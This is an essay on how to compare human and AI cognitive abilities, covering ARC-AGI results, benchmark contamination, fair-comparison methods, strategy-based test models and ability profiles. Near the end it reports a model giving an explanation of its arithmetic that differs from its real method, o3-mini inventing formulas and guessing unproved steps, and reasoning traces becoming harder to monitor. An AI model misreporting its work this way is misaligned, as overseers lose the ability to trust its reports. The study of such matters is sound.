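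The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children typically have before age four and which includes object persistence, simple counting and basic geometry. The design is meant to hold prior knowledge and experience fixed, so that differences in score reflect differences in generalization.

Two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 test scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, contains only puzzles that at least two members of the public solved without training.

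AI systems now score above 90% on both versions. In November 2026, AnotherWrapper's *arc agi* (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on ARC-AGI-1, with 98.5%. On the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same figures and adds that the system used open-source AI and had no internet access. The organizers ran a parallel competition in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. Faisal reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% or 100% on those games, depending on the software around it.

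Chollet's argument gives reasons to be careful with these scores. The systems have not seen the private puzzles, but they are no longer new to this type of puzzle. The team that won in 2025 generated large amounts of artificial training data, which can raise a system's skill without improving its ability to generalize. There are also signs that commercial models were trained on the benchmark. Testers give the models grids of numbers, which are shown to people as colours under a separate convention. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the organizers' analysis, reports that models used the correct colours even though nobody had mentioned them. This suggests that their training data included ARC puzzles, though it does not show that it included the private ones. It points to what Nwadike and colleagues call task contamination.

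In January 2026, before the latest results, Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI reasoning systems had made real progress and had some ability to adapt to new problems, but that the systems' knowledge still limited them. Under Chollet's stricter original rules, nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes. Taken literally, this would exclude any model trained on much of the web.

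Some much smaller systems are closer to what Chollet had in mind. CompressARC, which won third prize for research papers in 2025, has only 76,000 adjustable parameters. It isn't trained before it sees a puzzle, so it has no earlier puzzles to recall, although its designers built some assumptions into it. It learns each puzzle from that puzzle's own examples in about 20 minutes on a single graphics card, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. By his formula, it might rank above a model that scores 98.5% after training on a large part of the internet.

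ARC Prize's official *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and treats cost as a key measure of efficiency. But that cost does not include the model's earlier training, so a system trained on millions of practice puzzles can still look efficient.

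## The view that human methods are not the standard

People who hold the third view think an AI system can have an ability even if it doesn't use human methods, just as a pocket calculator can add even though it does so in binary, using electronic switches. They also say that a test designed for people can make an AI system look less capable than it is.

Recall can make a score too high, but other things can make it too low. Suppose Model B loses a quarter of its right answers because it writes them in a form that the marking program rejects. Its score drops from 0.68 to 0.51, which puts it 4 points behind the human instead of 13 points ahead, although it solves as many problems as before.

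### Fair comparisons

Firestone argues that some of the strangest machine failures are of this kind and are weak evidence of what the machine has learned. He draws on image recognition research to propose three ways to make comparisons fairer.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to give machines human limits. A slight change to a photograph can make a neural network label an orange as a power drill, even when people can't see the change. Researchers took this as a sign that networks process images very differently from people. But a network receives the exact values in the image file, while a person looks at a screen, and some of the changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Elsayed and colleagues therefore placed a model of the human retina in front of the networks. The changes that still made the networks mislabel images also affected people. When a photograph of a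 cat had been altered so that the networks labeled it a dog, people who saw it briefly tended to call it a dog too.

Researchers can also make the comparison fairer by giving people the machine's limits. Some networks confidently label a pattern of grey bars "crossword puzzle", which no person would say unprompted. But these networks can only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from labels on that list, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

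In other cases, a fair comparison requires testing people and AI on different materials. People can recognize an airplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece gets slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but Funke and colleagues noticed that the pieces had been selected to suit people. Networks showed the same sharp drop when tested on pieces selected to suit them.

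Fairer tests can also confirm a difference. Researchers once raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language, in case only his vocal tract kept him from speaking. He learned some words but never the grammar. Firestone gives a similar example for machines, a 2018 study in which nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not clearly above chance after a million. Neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of labels could explain this, so Firestone accepts it as a real difference between people and that type of network.

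His proposals don't settle which limits are superficial. Limited working memory stops people from following very long sentences, and linguists usually treat this limit as separate from knowledge of grammar. But an interpreter has to follow speech as it comes, so someone hiring one would count the same limit as part of the candidate's ability. Whether a tester should remove a limit therefore depends on what the comparison is for.

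### A case from grammar

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" must agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews how well people and language models handle such nested sentences. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, both models from 2019. The models were almost perfect when the inner noun stood next to its verb, as in "the man holds". When a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" separated them, accuracy fell below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between singular and plural, so the models were probably following a misleading cue. People generally do better than the models on these longer sentences.

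Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that this comparison was unequal because the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the sentences. He tested two versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, after showing them two or eight example sentences. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version beat people on almost all the nested structures. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples. According to Lappin, even the two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions people had received. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

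Two examples can hardly teach a model English grammar, so they probably made the task clear. Chinchilla is also much larger than GPT-2, which may explain part of the change from the earlier study. But size can't explain why the same model did better with eight examples than with two.

These are early results from older models, and later work has complicated them. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen's (2025) argument that language models now outperform people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to a large amount of preceding text, whereas human memory becomes strained. If so, the models are better at this task partly because their strategy differs from ours.

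Understanding a nested sentence is harder than choosing the right form of a verb. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked models 9,720 questions about sentences with one to six nested clauses. For example, "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has two, and a typical question is who chased the cat. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 80% of the questions correctly at one clause and between 24% and 52% at six. The paper's pilot study with people stopped at four clauses and had only 24 participants, so it cannot show whether people or models do better at six.

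*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects to applying the distinction between competence and performance to language models. People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" because their time and memory are limited, but it argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change what a language model does with such a sentence. That may have been reasonable for models that answer immediately, but Madhusudan and colleagues found that models that write a reasoning trace first were more accurate on nested sentences. Lampinen's examples also changed what a model did without changing the model.

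### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

People often warn against anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in machines. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) warns against two errors in the other direction.

They call one *auxiliary oversight*, which means overlooking side factors that make a model perform badly at something it is competent to do. The missing instructions in the grammar study are one such factor. Another is asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical, instead of checking whether it assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a faulty one. The question tests the model's ability to interpret the request as well as its grammar. Hu and Levy showed in 2023 that the two methods are not equivalent, and Hu and Frank showed in 2024 that such extra demands can hide what smaller models can do.

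The other error, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing a model's strategy as not real competence because it differs from the human one. A small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023 shows how this could be a mistake. They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it answered nearly all the others correctly, so it was not just recalling answers.

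When the researchers examined the network, they found that it represents the numbers as positions on circles. For each possible answer x to the sum of a and b, it calculates roughly

cos(2πk(a + b − x)/113)

for a few whole numbers k, and adds up the results. With 100, 50 and x = 37, the fraction is exactly k, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. Every other x gives a smaller value, so the right answer gets the highest total. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. Nobody would use cosines, but the method works for every pair, and it is hard to see what is missing from this network's ability to do such sums.

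*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) extends the criticism to how researchers develop models. It questions several assumptions, including that language models must reason in natural language and that researchers should evaluate them on tests originally meant for people.

A related mistake is to compare machines with an idealized person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation" and argues that critics of AI have been much less sceptical about human abilities than about those of machines. For example, a critic might dismiss a model for relying on familiar patterns, even though chess masters also rely heavily on them.

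Not every objection to an unfamiliar strategy is biased. A critic who rejects a strategy because it fails on slightly different problems is objecting to its results, and the objection would apply equally to a person who used it.

### Real abilities and shortcuts

A shortcut relies on something that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't make it right. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a reader who ignores the grammar can still guess who chased whom, because dogs chase cats. To detect this shortcut, Madhusudan and colleagues paired plausible sentences with implausible ones of the same structure, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A solver that relies on grammar alone should do equally well on both.

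With one or two nested clauses, the models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. With three or more, they did better on the plausible ones, and at six the average difference was more than 9 percentage points. This average combines larger differences in opposite directions. For Claude, the median difference across question types and levels of nesting was 26.8 points in favour of plausible sentences. But on questions about what an event led to, plausibility made the models less accurate.

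The paper concludes that models abandon structural analysis for associations as sentences become more complex. The widening difference alone doesn't show this. Suppose a solver works out the structure of a sentence with probability s and otherwise guesses from plausibility. If the guess is right with probability g for plausible sentences and h for implausible ones, the difference in accuracy is

(1 − s)(g − h).

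With g = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the difference is 4 points when s is 0.9 and 24 points when s is 0.4. The solver in this example keeps trying the same method, but it fails more often when the nesting is deeper, and it then makes its best guess, as a person might. The reasoning traces are better evidence for the paper's conclusion, because in some of them the models chose a plausible reading over the one the grammar requires, or refused to report an implausible event.

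The sentences in each pair also differ in vocabulary. The implausible set includes verbs such as "echolocated" and "trumpeted at", so unusual wording may account for some of the difference.

A good test of whether a strategy is a real ability is whether it works across varied cases, but the cases have to vary in the right way. A thousand plausible sentences about different animals, jobs and vehicles would not expose a solver that guesses from plausibility, while a few implausible ones might, so the tester needs some idea of which shortcut to look for.

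It is also unclear how wide a range of cases a strategy must handle to count as more than a shortcut. Every solver fails somewhere, and most people fail on sentences with three or four nested clauses. If such failures proved that a strategy was a shortcut, people would have no grammatical ability either. It makes more sense to attribute an ability over a stated range, such as agreement in sentences with up to two nested clauses.

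If a system succeeds on cases chosen to defeat the likely shortcuts, that seems enough to show that it can do the task within a stated range. This success doesn't show how the system does the task, since a complete table of answers would also pass, and it doesn't guarantee success outside the range. Knowing the method helps predict whether it would work there. For example, someone who understands why the cosine formula works knows that it would also work for remainders after division by 127, although the network would need new training to use it.

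Sometimes the dispute is about the task. When Geirhos and colleagues showed image-recognition networks a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, many networks answered "elephant", while people said "cat". In ordinary photographs, texture and shape nearly always agree, so both strategies work. After training on images in which texture did not indicate the object, the networks used shape too. Firestone concludes that they had been able to use shape all along but the task hadn't required it. That goes a little too far. Retraining changes a network, so the experiment shows that networks of this type can learn to use shape, not that the original ones already could.

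Whether using texture was a shortcut depends on why "cat" is the right answer. No animal has a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, so "cat" is right mainly because people would say it. If the task is to name things as people do, human judgement is part of the task, even if any method is allowed.

### When people are the right standard

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish *human-level* from *human-like* intelligence. A human-level system gets at least as many answers right as people do, by whatever method. A human-like system responds as people do, with similar errors, uncertainty and spread of opinions. A system can be human-level without being human-like, and vice versa.

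Human responses are the right standard if the aim is a human-like system, and the paper argues that many benchmarks use the wrong standard. The researchers took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral judgement, and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people. On average, the responses matched the official answers 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 88%, on simple ethical questions. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, it was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

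One of these remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The benchmark classifies it as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69.4 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive, so a model that agreed with them would lose a point.

An average agreement of 69.7% is possible even if most people chose the official answer to every question, so it does not mean that 30% of the official answers are wrong. But if seven in ten people chose the official answer each time, a model that always gave it would be unlike the population, because three in ten people would disagree with it. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models with people on the whole distribution of responses and on confidence.

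Similarity to humans matters for some practical purposes. People find it easier to work with a system whose behaviour they can predict, and researchers who use models to simulate study participants need them to make human mistakes. Ying and colleagues don't extend their recommendations to tasks such as proving theorems or predicting protein structures, where copying human errors could do harm. They also say that these may not apply in the same way to tests of abstract reasoning at the level of the best human performers, such as ARC-AGI.

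Even in its own domain, their standard applies only to responses. They explicitly allow that a system could reach human-like judgements through internal processes unlike a person's. So they don't contradict Millière and Rathkopf, who object to treating the human method as a requirement for competence.

Close agreement with people can also disappear when conditions change. Lappin describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which people and models rated how natural sentences sound. When the sentences appeared without a picture, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. When a picture came first, people's ratings hardly changed, but the models rated bad sentences higher and good ones lower. People do the same after reading a passage of text, which they apparently find harder to ignore than a picture.

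Ranking systems by accuracy can produce the opposite order from ranking them by similarity to humans. A model that handles nested sentences better than people do is preferable for correcting grammar, but a psychologist who wants to simulate human readers needs one that makes errors on the same sentences people do.

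## The view that abilities should be measured separately

A model's total score on a grammar test can hide the fact that it beats people on some sentences and loses to them on others. Some researchers therefore want to replace the total with a profile, which gives a separate estimate for each ability the test draws on. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with the high jump. We can predict that an athlete who can clear two metres will fail at three, but we can predict much less if we know only that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because the bar may have been low.

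A percentage also leaves out which attempts succeeded. Two people can each get half the questions on a test right without getting any of the same questions right, perhaps because they solve them in different ways.

### Patterns of right answers

Standard models of test scores give each person one level of ability, which closely follows the percentage of questions they get right. Mislevy and Verhelst (1987), in *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies*, argue that this works well if everyone uses the same strategy but can mislead if they don't. Their own model, which the journal *Psychometrika* published in 1990, divides test takers into groups by strategy. In its simplest version, the chance that someone in group g solves item j is

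1 / (1 + exp(b_jg − θ_g)),

where θ_g is the person's ability with that strategy and b_jg is the item's difficulty for people who use it. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and rises as ability increases.

Suppose two people each have an ability of 0 with their own strategy, and the item that is easy for one is hard for the other:

| Strategy | Difficulty of item 1 | Chance on item 1 | Difficulty of item 2 | Chance on item 2 | Expected right answers |
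|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.73 | +1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| B | +1 | 0.27 | −1 | 0.73 | 1 |

Both strategies give an average of one right answer out of two, so identifying which one a person used requires looking at which items they got right, not their total. The chance of getting only item 1 right is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 with strategy A and 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.07 with strategy B. If the strategies are equally common, a person with this pattern has an 88% chance of using A. Getting both items right is equally likely with either strategy, as is getting both wrong, so neither result helps identify the strategy.

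Mislevy and Verhelst's example is a test in which people decide whether two drawings show the same object turned to different angles. Some people rotate the object in their mind, which gets harder the further they have to turn it. Others compare the object's features one by one, which gets harder the more features there are. Suppose a test has three items, and three quarters of the people taking it rotate while the rest compare features. If someone misses the item that is easiest for rotators but solves the other two, the chance that this person compares features rises from 25% to 72%.

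Measuring abilities separately only works if researchers have a theory of what makes an item hard for each strategy, and if the test includes items that distinguish between the strategies. According to Mislevy and Verhelst, most tests lack such items because test makers try to avoid items that make total scores less reliable.

The model also assumes that each person uses one strategy throughout, but Siegler's research on addition, as cited in Galyardt's *Modeling Student Strategy Usage with Mixed Membership Models* (2012), found that 99% of students use more than one. Mislevy and Verhelst suggest adding a group of people who pick the easier strategy for each item. In the example above, someone in this group who is equally good at both strategies would have a 0.73 chance of success on each item. Rijkes and Kelderman, in *Latent-response Rasch models for strategy shifts in problem-solving processes*,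 describe a model that lets people switch strategies and illustrate it with balance-beam problems that 484 Dutch children solved.

### Rankings that depend on the questions

An item shows *differential item functioning* when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of solving it. Mislevy and Verhelst give a possible example from research on how students think about electricity. Students who picture it as flowing water should do better on battery problems, while those who picture it as a crowd squeezing through turnstiles should do better on resistor problems.

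If the chances are 0.73 and 0.27, as before, the water students would average 6.4 right answers on a test with eight battery problems and two resistor problems, and the crowd students would average 3.6. With two battery problems and eight resistor problems, the averages would be reversed. Neither test shows which students are better at circuits in general. An employer whose work is 80% batteries could still use the first test, because its mix of problems matches the job.

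Comparing θ across the groups doesn't show which group is more able. If we add 1 to the crowd students' abilities and to the difficulty of every item for them, the model predicts exactly the same answers. The crowd students could therefore be more able people facing harder items or less able people facing easier ones. Mislevy and Verhelst claim only that abilities are comparable among people who use the same strategy. To put both groups on one scale, researchers would need some items known to be equally hard for both. Such items are difficult to find for people and AI systems that may use unfamiliar strategies.

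Two solvers can still be ranked overall unless each is better than the other at some kind of problem. A water student with an ability of 3 would have a 98% chance of getting a battery problem right and an 88% chance of getting a resistor problem right. This student would beat a crowd student with an ability of 0 on any mix of the two, though the size of the lead would still depend on the mix.

### Inferring abilities from task demands

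Many methods in psychology estimate abilities by comparing large numbers of people. These methods suit AI less well because there are fewer systems and they keep changing. Burden and colleagues instead infer a single system's abilities from its own results on many varied tasks. Their method, which they call a *measurement layout*, is a network of formulas that connects a task's demands and a system's abilities to the system's chance of success.

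To build a layout, researchers describe each task by its demands, such as how far away a reward is or how long it stays hidden. They assume the system has an unknown level of each matching ability, often measured in the same units as the demand. An S-shaped curve like the one above converts the difference between ability and demand into a chance of success. If a task needs several abilities at once, the layout multiplies the chances. For example, a system with a 90% chance of steering to the reward and a 20% chance of remembering where it is will succeed 18% of the time.

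Researchers then work backwards from the results using Bayesian inference. They usually begin by treating all levels of an ability as equally plausible, then give more weight to the levels that best predict the system's successes and failures. In a simplified example with made-up figures, a system may or may not be able to navigate, and may or may not have *object permanence*, the understanding that things out of sight still exist. Each is 50% likely at first. The system succeeds 90% of the time at using an ability it has and 10% of the time at using one it lacks. If it fails a task that needs both abilities, the chance that it has object permanence falls to 37%. If it then passes a task that needs only navigation, the chance falls further, to 22%, because poor navigation has become a less likely reason for the earlier failure.

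Burden and colleagues analysed 68 competition agents. Two of them each succeeded on 78% of the tasks and had similar vision estimates, but their navigation estimates were 2.9 and 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 5.3. The researchers couldn't check these estimates directly because nobody knew the agents' real abilities.

For a stricter test, the researchers split into two teams. Team A simulated the results of 30 imaginary agents on 2,188 tasks. In some tasks, a reward drops behind one of several screens, and the agent can choose only one place to look. In others, the reward stays visible, which helps show whether an agent fails because it lacks object permanence or because it steers badly. Team B built the layout and inferred each agent's abilities without knowing how Team A had designed the agents.

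Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly, and was especially good at finding a single weakness, such as trouble avoiding lava. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28, but it was 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features that Team B had included in the layout. The researchers also used the layout to predict results on tasks they had held back. These predictions were better than those based on each agent's overall success rate for 21 agents, equally good for 4 and worse for 5.

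A profile can wrongly show that an agent has an ability. Team B concluded that two agents had object permanence when they did not. These agents, which the researchers call "fraudsters", went to where they had last seen the reward. This strategy failed only on some tasks adapted from experiments with chicks, in which the reward rolls behind a screen while the lights are out. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks tested object permanence in this way, so the failures had little influence on the estimate.

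Another agent could find hidden rewards in tasks based on a game with three cups, but in hardly any others. Team B's layout did not include the type of task. The cup tasks were also the only hidden-reward tasks without platforms, so Team B wrongly concluded that the agent had trouble with platforms. This explanation still predicted the held-back results almost perfectly, with an average squared error of 0.012, against 0.250 for predictions from the overall success rate. It did so because the held-back tasks came from the same collection, where platforms and task type were linked in the same way. A cup task with a platform would have exposed the mistake. Accurate predictions on similar tasks therefore don't prove that a profile has identified the right abilities.

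### Profiles for workplace tasks

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues published a study that used measurement layouts to assess language models for office and manual work. They started with 18 abilities, such as planning and working memory, and wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of each ability a question requires. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, then rated nearly 20,000 questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities because the ratings disagreed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that required one ability often required others.

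The researchers used the answers of six Google and OpenAI models to estimate a profile for each. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, had also helped to rate the questions, although the researchers point out that it was applying scales written by people. All six profiles had a similar shape. The models were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, object permanence and reasoning about how to use things. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, led mainly because they were better at planning and at combining and controlling information.

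The researchers also surveyed 410 employees about their work. Each chose five important activities and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities it needed most. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowledge of procedures received the most points for nearly every activity. The researchers combined these weights with the models' profiles to score how suitable each model was for each activity.

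Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second. The profiles were therefore no more useful than a single ranking for choosing the best of these six models. They were more useful for comparing the four lower-ranked models. GPT-4o mini, for example, led the other three at building rapport. Profiles may be more useful for comparing people with AI systems, whose strengths probably differ more, but the study did not measure people's cognitive abilities. Prunty and colleagues propose doing this later with questions from the same collection.

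The suitability scores also don't measure how likely it is that a model can do a job. The employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it they needed. For example, planning may be the most important ability for an activity that requires only very simple plans.

Before profiling the models, Prunty and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated systems with known abilities. The results depended on how they assumed abilities combine. The correlation between the systems' true and estimated ability to combine and control information was 0.61 when strengths could fully make up for weaknesses, and 0.83 when weaknesses counted for more.

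The assumption about the baseline, a number in the formula that raises or lowers the chance of success on every question, was even more important. With a separate baseline for each system, the researchers recovered the shape of the profiles well (a correlation of 0.92) but hardly recovered the systems' overall levels (0.12). With one baseline for all systems, the correlation for overall levels rose to 0.98. Separate baselines obscure overall levels because, as with the water and crowd students, raising all of a system's abilities and lowering its baseline by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. A comparison of people with AI systems would have to justify a shared baseline, or it could only show where each is relatively strong or weak.

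The researchers used the same assumptions to simulate the systems and to analyse them. As they acknowledge, the simulation shows that the method works if the assumptions are true, but not that they are true of real tasks.

### Knowledge, reasoning and workarounds

Psychologists have long distinguished stored knowledge from reasoning with new material. In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell called these *crystallized* and *fluid* intelligence. A vocabulary test mainly measures the first, and a puzzle with unfamiliar shapes mainly measures the second. One reason to keep them apart is that fluid reasoning tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary often keeps growing into people's sixties. The distinction resembles the earlier formula's distinction between recalling an answer and working it out, but psychologists measure the two abilities with different questions instead of splitting a single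 score.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory builds on this distinction. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapt the theory to AI. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and award up to 10 points for each of ten abilities. *On-the-spot reasoning* corresponds to fluid reasoning and *general knowledge* to stored knowledge, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes. These are their scores for two OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025:

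| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets 90% of the available points for the first four abilities but only 35% for the other six. Its total of 57 out of 100 therefore depends on weighting all ten equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept is just one of several reasonable choices. They recommend publishing the whole profile because a system could have a total score of 90 and still be unable to store any new memories.

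Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds in which a strength in one ability hides a weakness in another "capability contortions." For example, a model that cannot store new memories can still answer questions about a large program if someone puts the whole program into its prompt. The model then relies on its working memory and has to read everything again in the next session. Letting a model search for facts it would otherwise get wrong hides both its unreliable recall and its lack of a lasting record of its own experiences.

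People use notebooks and reference books too, so someone who judges only by results may ask why workarounds should count against a model. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rereading everything takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information. These are claims about results, so testers can check them. If a model with good notes did month-long projects as well as a person, a score of zero for memory storage would still describe the model but would not predict what it could do with its notes. Prunty and colleagues likewise point out that their profiles describe models on their own, and that added software may supply an ability the model lacks.

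### Categories made for people

Researchers developed Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory mainly with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The resulting categories describe how people differ. They can miss abilities that almost all adults have, such as object permanence, because these hardly affect the differences between adults' scores. An AI system may lack such an ability while having others that are rare in people.

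AI systems may also have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for storing new memories. A person could have a similar profile only if they lost the ability to form memories after acquiring their knowledge, as can happen with amnesia. A model acquires its knowledge during training and may store nothing afterwards.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts the century of test construction behind the theory as an advantage, but separates this from the decisions Hendrycks and colleagues made when applying the theory to AI, such as how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what score counts as AGI. Evidence for the theory in people does not show that these decisions are right for AI.

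Burden and colleagues avoid some of these problems by starting from the demands of a task instead of categories of human ability. They also warn that AI systems may solve tasks by very different internal methods. But a task's demands can depend on the method used to solve it. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes an ability as something necessary, though not sufficient, for good performance on a range of tasks, as spatial abilities are for driving. In Mislevy and Verhelst's example, turning a drawing by 180 degrees makes a test item hard for people who rotate the drawing mentally, but not for people who compare its features. If a layout listed mental rotation as a demand for everyone, someone good at comparing features would seem excellent at rotation.

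Prunty and colleagues see the same difficulty in programming. They write that human programmers rely heavily on planning and knowledge of procedures, while AI systems often succeed through statistical pattern matching. Weights from human programmers may therefore not fit AI systems. Researchers could build a separate layout for each strategy, as Mislevy and Verhelst give each strategy its own difficulties, but they would first need to know which strategies AI systems might use.

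A model that leaves out a strategy can still seem to fit the data. Mislevy and Verhelst simulated 1,200 people taking a four-item test, of whom 200 guessed every answer. They then fitted a model that assumed nobody had guessed. It passed a standard test of fit, even though it estimated the difference in difficulty between the easiest and hardest items as 0.58 instead of the true 0.92. A model that allowed for a group of guessers estimated the difference as 0.90 and the share of guessers as 16.4%, close to the true 16.7%.

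Even the better model could rarely identify which individuals had guessed. Only people who got all four items wrong were more likely than not to have guessed. Mislevy and Verhelst suggest using more items, perhaps fifty, including some that are very hard for people who don't guess. They also suggest recording how long people take and which wrong answers they choose, since these may differ between strategies even when the scores do not.

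## Can an outsider tell which strategy was used?

Mislevy and Verhelst could rarely tell who had guessed, because they looked only at which answers were right. Researchers who study AI models can often get more evidence by reading the model's working, changing the problem, asking the model what rule it used, or looking for statistical and stylistic signs of a strategy.

### Reading the work

Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 reasoning traces from o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, for their study *Beyond benchmark scores*. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had tested the model on some of these problems and sent Epoch the raw traces, which outsiders can rarely see. Thirteen of the 29 traces ended in a correct answer.

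The mathematicians all considered the model extremely knowledgeable. On about two thirds of the traces, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant mathematical results. It often did so even on problems deliberately written to hide which techniques they required, so it was probably not just matching the wording of a question to a stored answer. But about 75% of the traces contained invented or misremembered material, often terms and formulas. Sometimes the model wrote "(…)" in place of the part of a formula it couldn't reproduce, and it tried to fetch information from web addresses that didn't exist.

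The traces also showed that the model guessed some steps. In one case it noticed a pattern, made a correct conjecture and used it to reach the right answer without trying to prove it. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing". The mathematicians found it in a substantial minority of the 13 correct traces, and found none in more than half. The problems are meant to be hard to guess, but only the final answer is scored, so an unproved step doesn't lower the score if it happens to be true. Someone who saw only the answer would not know that a step had been guessed, and so could not consider whether the answer deserved credit.

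The mathematicians rated how human the reasoning was from 1 (not human at all) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human mathematician), and their ratings varied with the rater and the trace. Some admired the model's curiosity and its habit of trying quick experiments to understand a problem. Others found that it had a few favourite ideas and made no real progress after trying them. One compared it to a graduate student who has read a great deal but absorbed little of it. The model also, oddly, kept repeating its final answer.

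These ratings are hard to interpret because the mathematicians read only the model's traces. People's private thoughts may be repetitive too, as Ho and colleagues point out, but mathematicians don't publish them. A fairer test would mix the traces with transcripts of mathematicians thinking aloud, as de Groot's chess players did, without telling the raters which were which. The study is also small, and the complaints about creativity may no longer apply because OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

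A trace shows what is missing from the written work, such as a proof, more reliably than it shows how the model found its answer. A model that has memorized an answer could still write out a derivation of it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that traces may not be faithful and say that checking this was not a priority for their survey.

A model's explanation of how it solved a problem can differ from the method it used. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total at roughly 92, while another calculated that the last digit must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, these results give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method also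 gives 95, so nobody could have detected the mismatch from the answer and the explanation alone.

The model gave this explanation after answering, whereas a reasoning trace comes before the answer and can contribute to it. If a calculation is too long for a model to do without writing anything down, the intermediate results in its trace are probably part of its method. Researchers can check this with Nwadike and colleagues' test of changing a step, just as Siegler could check children's reports against their solution times.

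Most outsiders can't run such a test on the leading commercial models, because they see at most a summary of the trace. Traces may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A mathematician reading a summary is likely to have more difficulty than OpenAI, which has full access.

### Changing the problem

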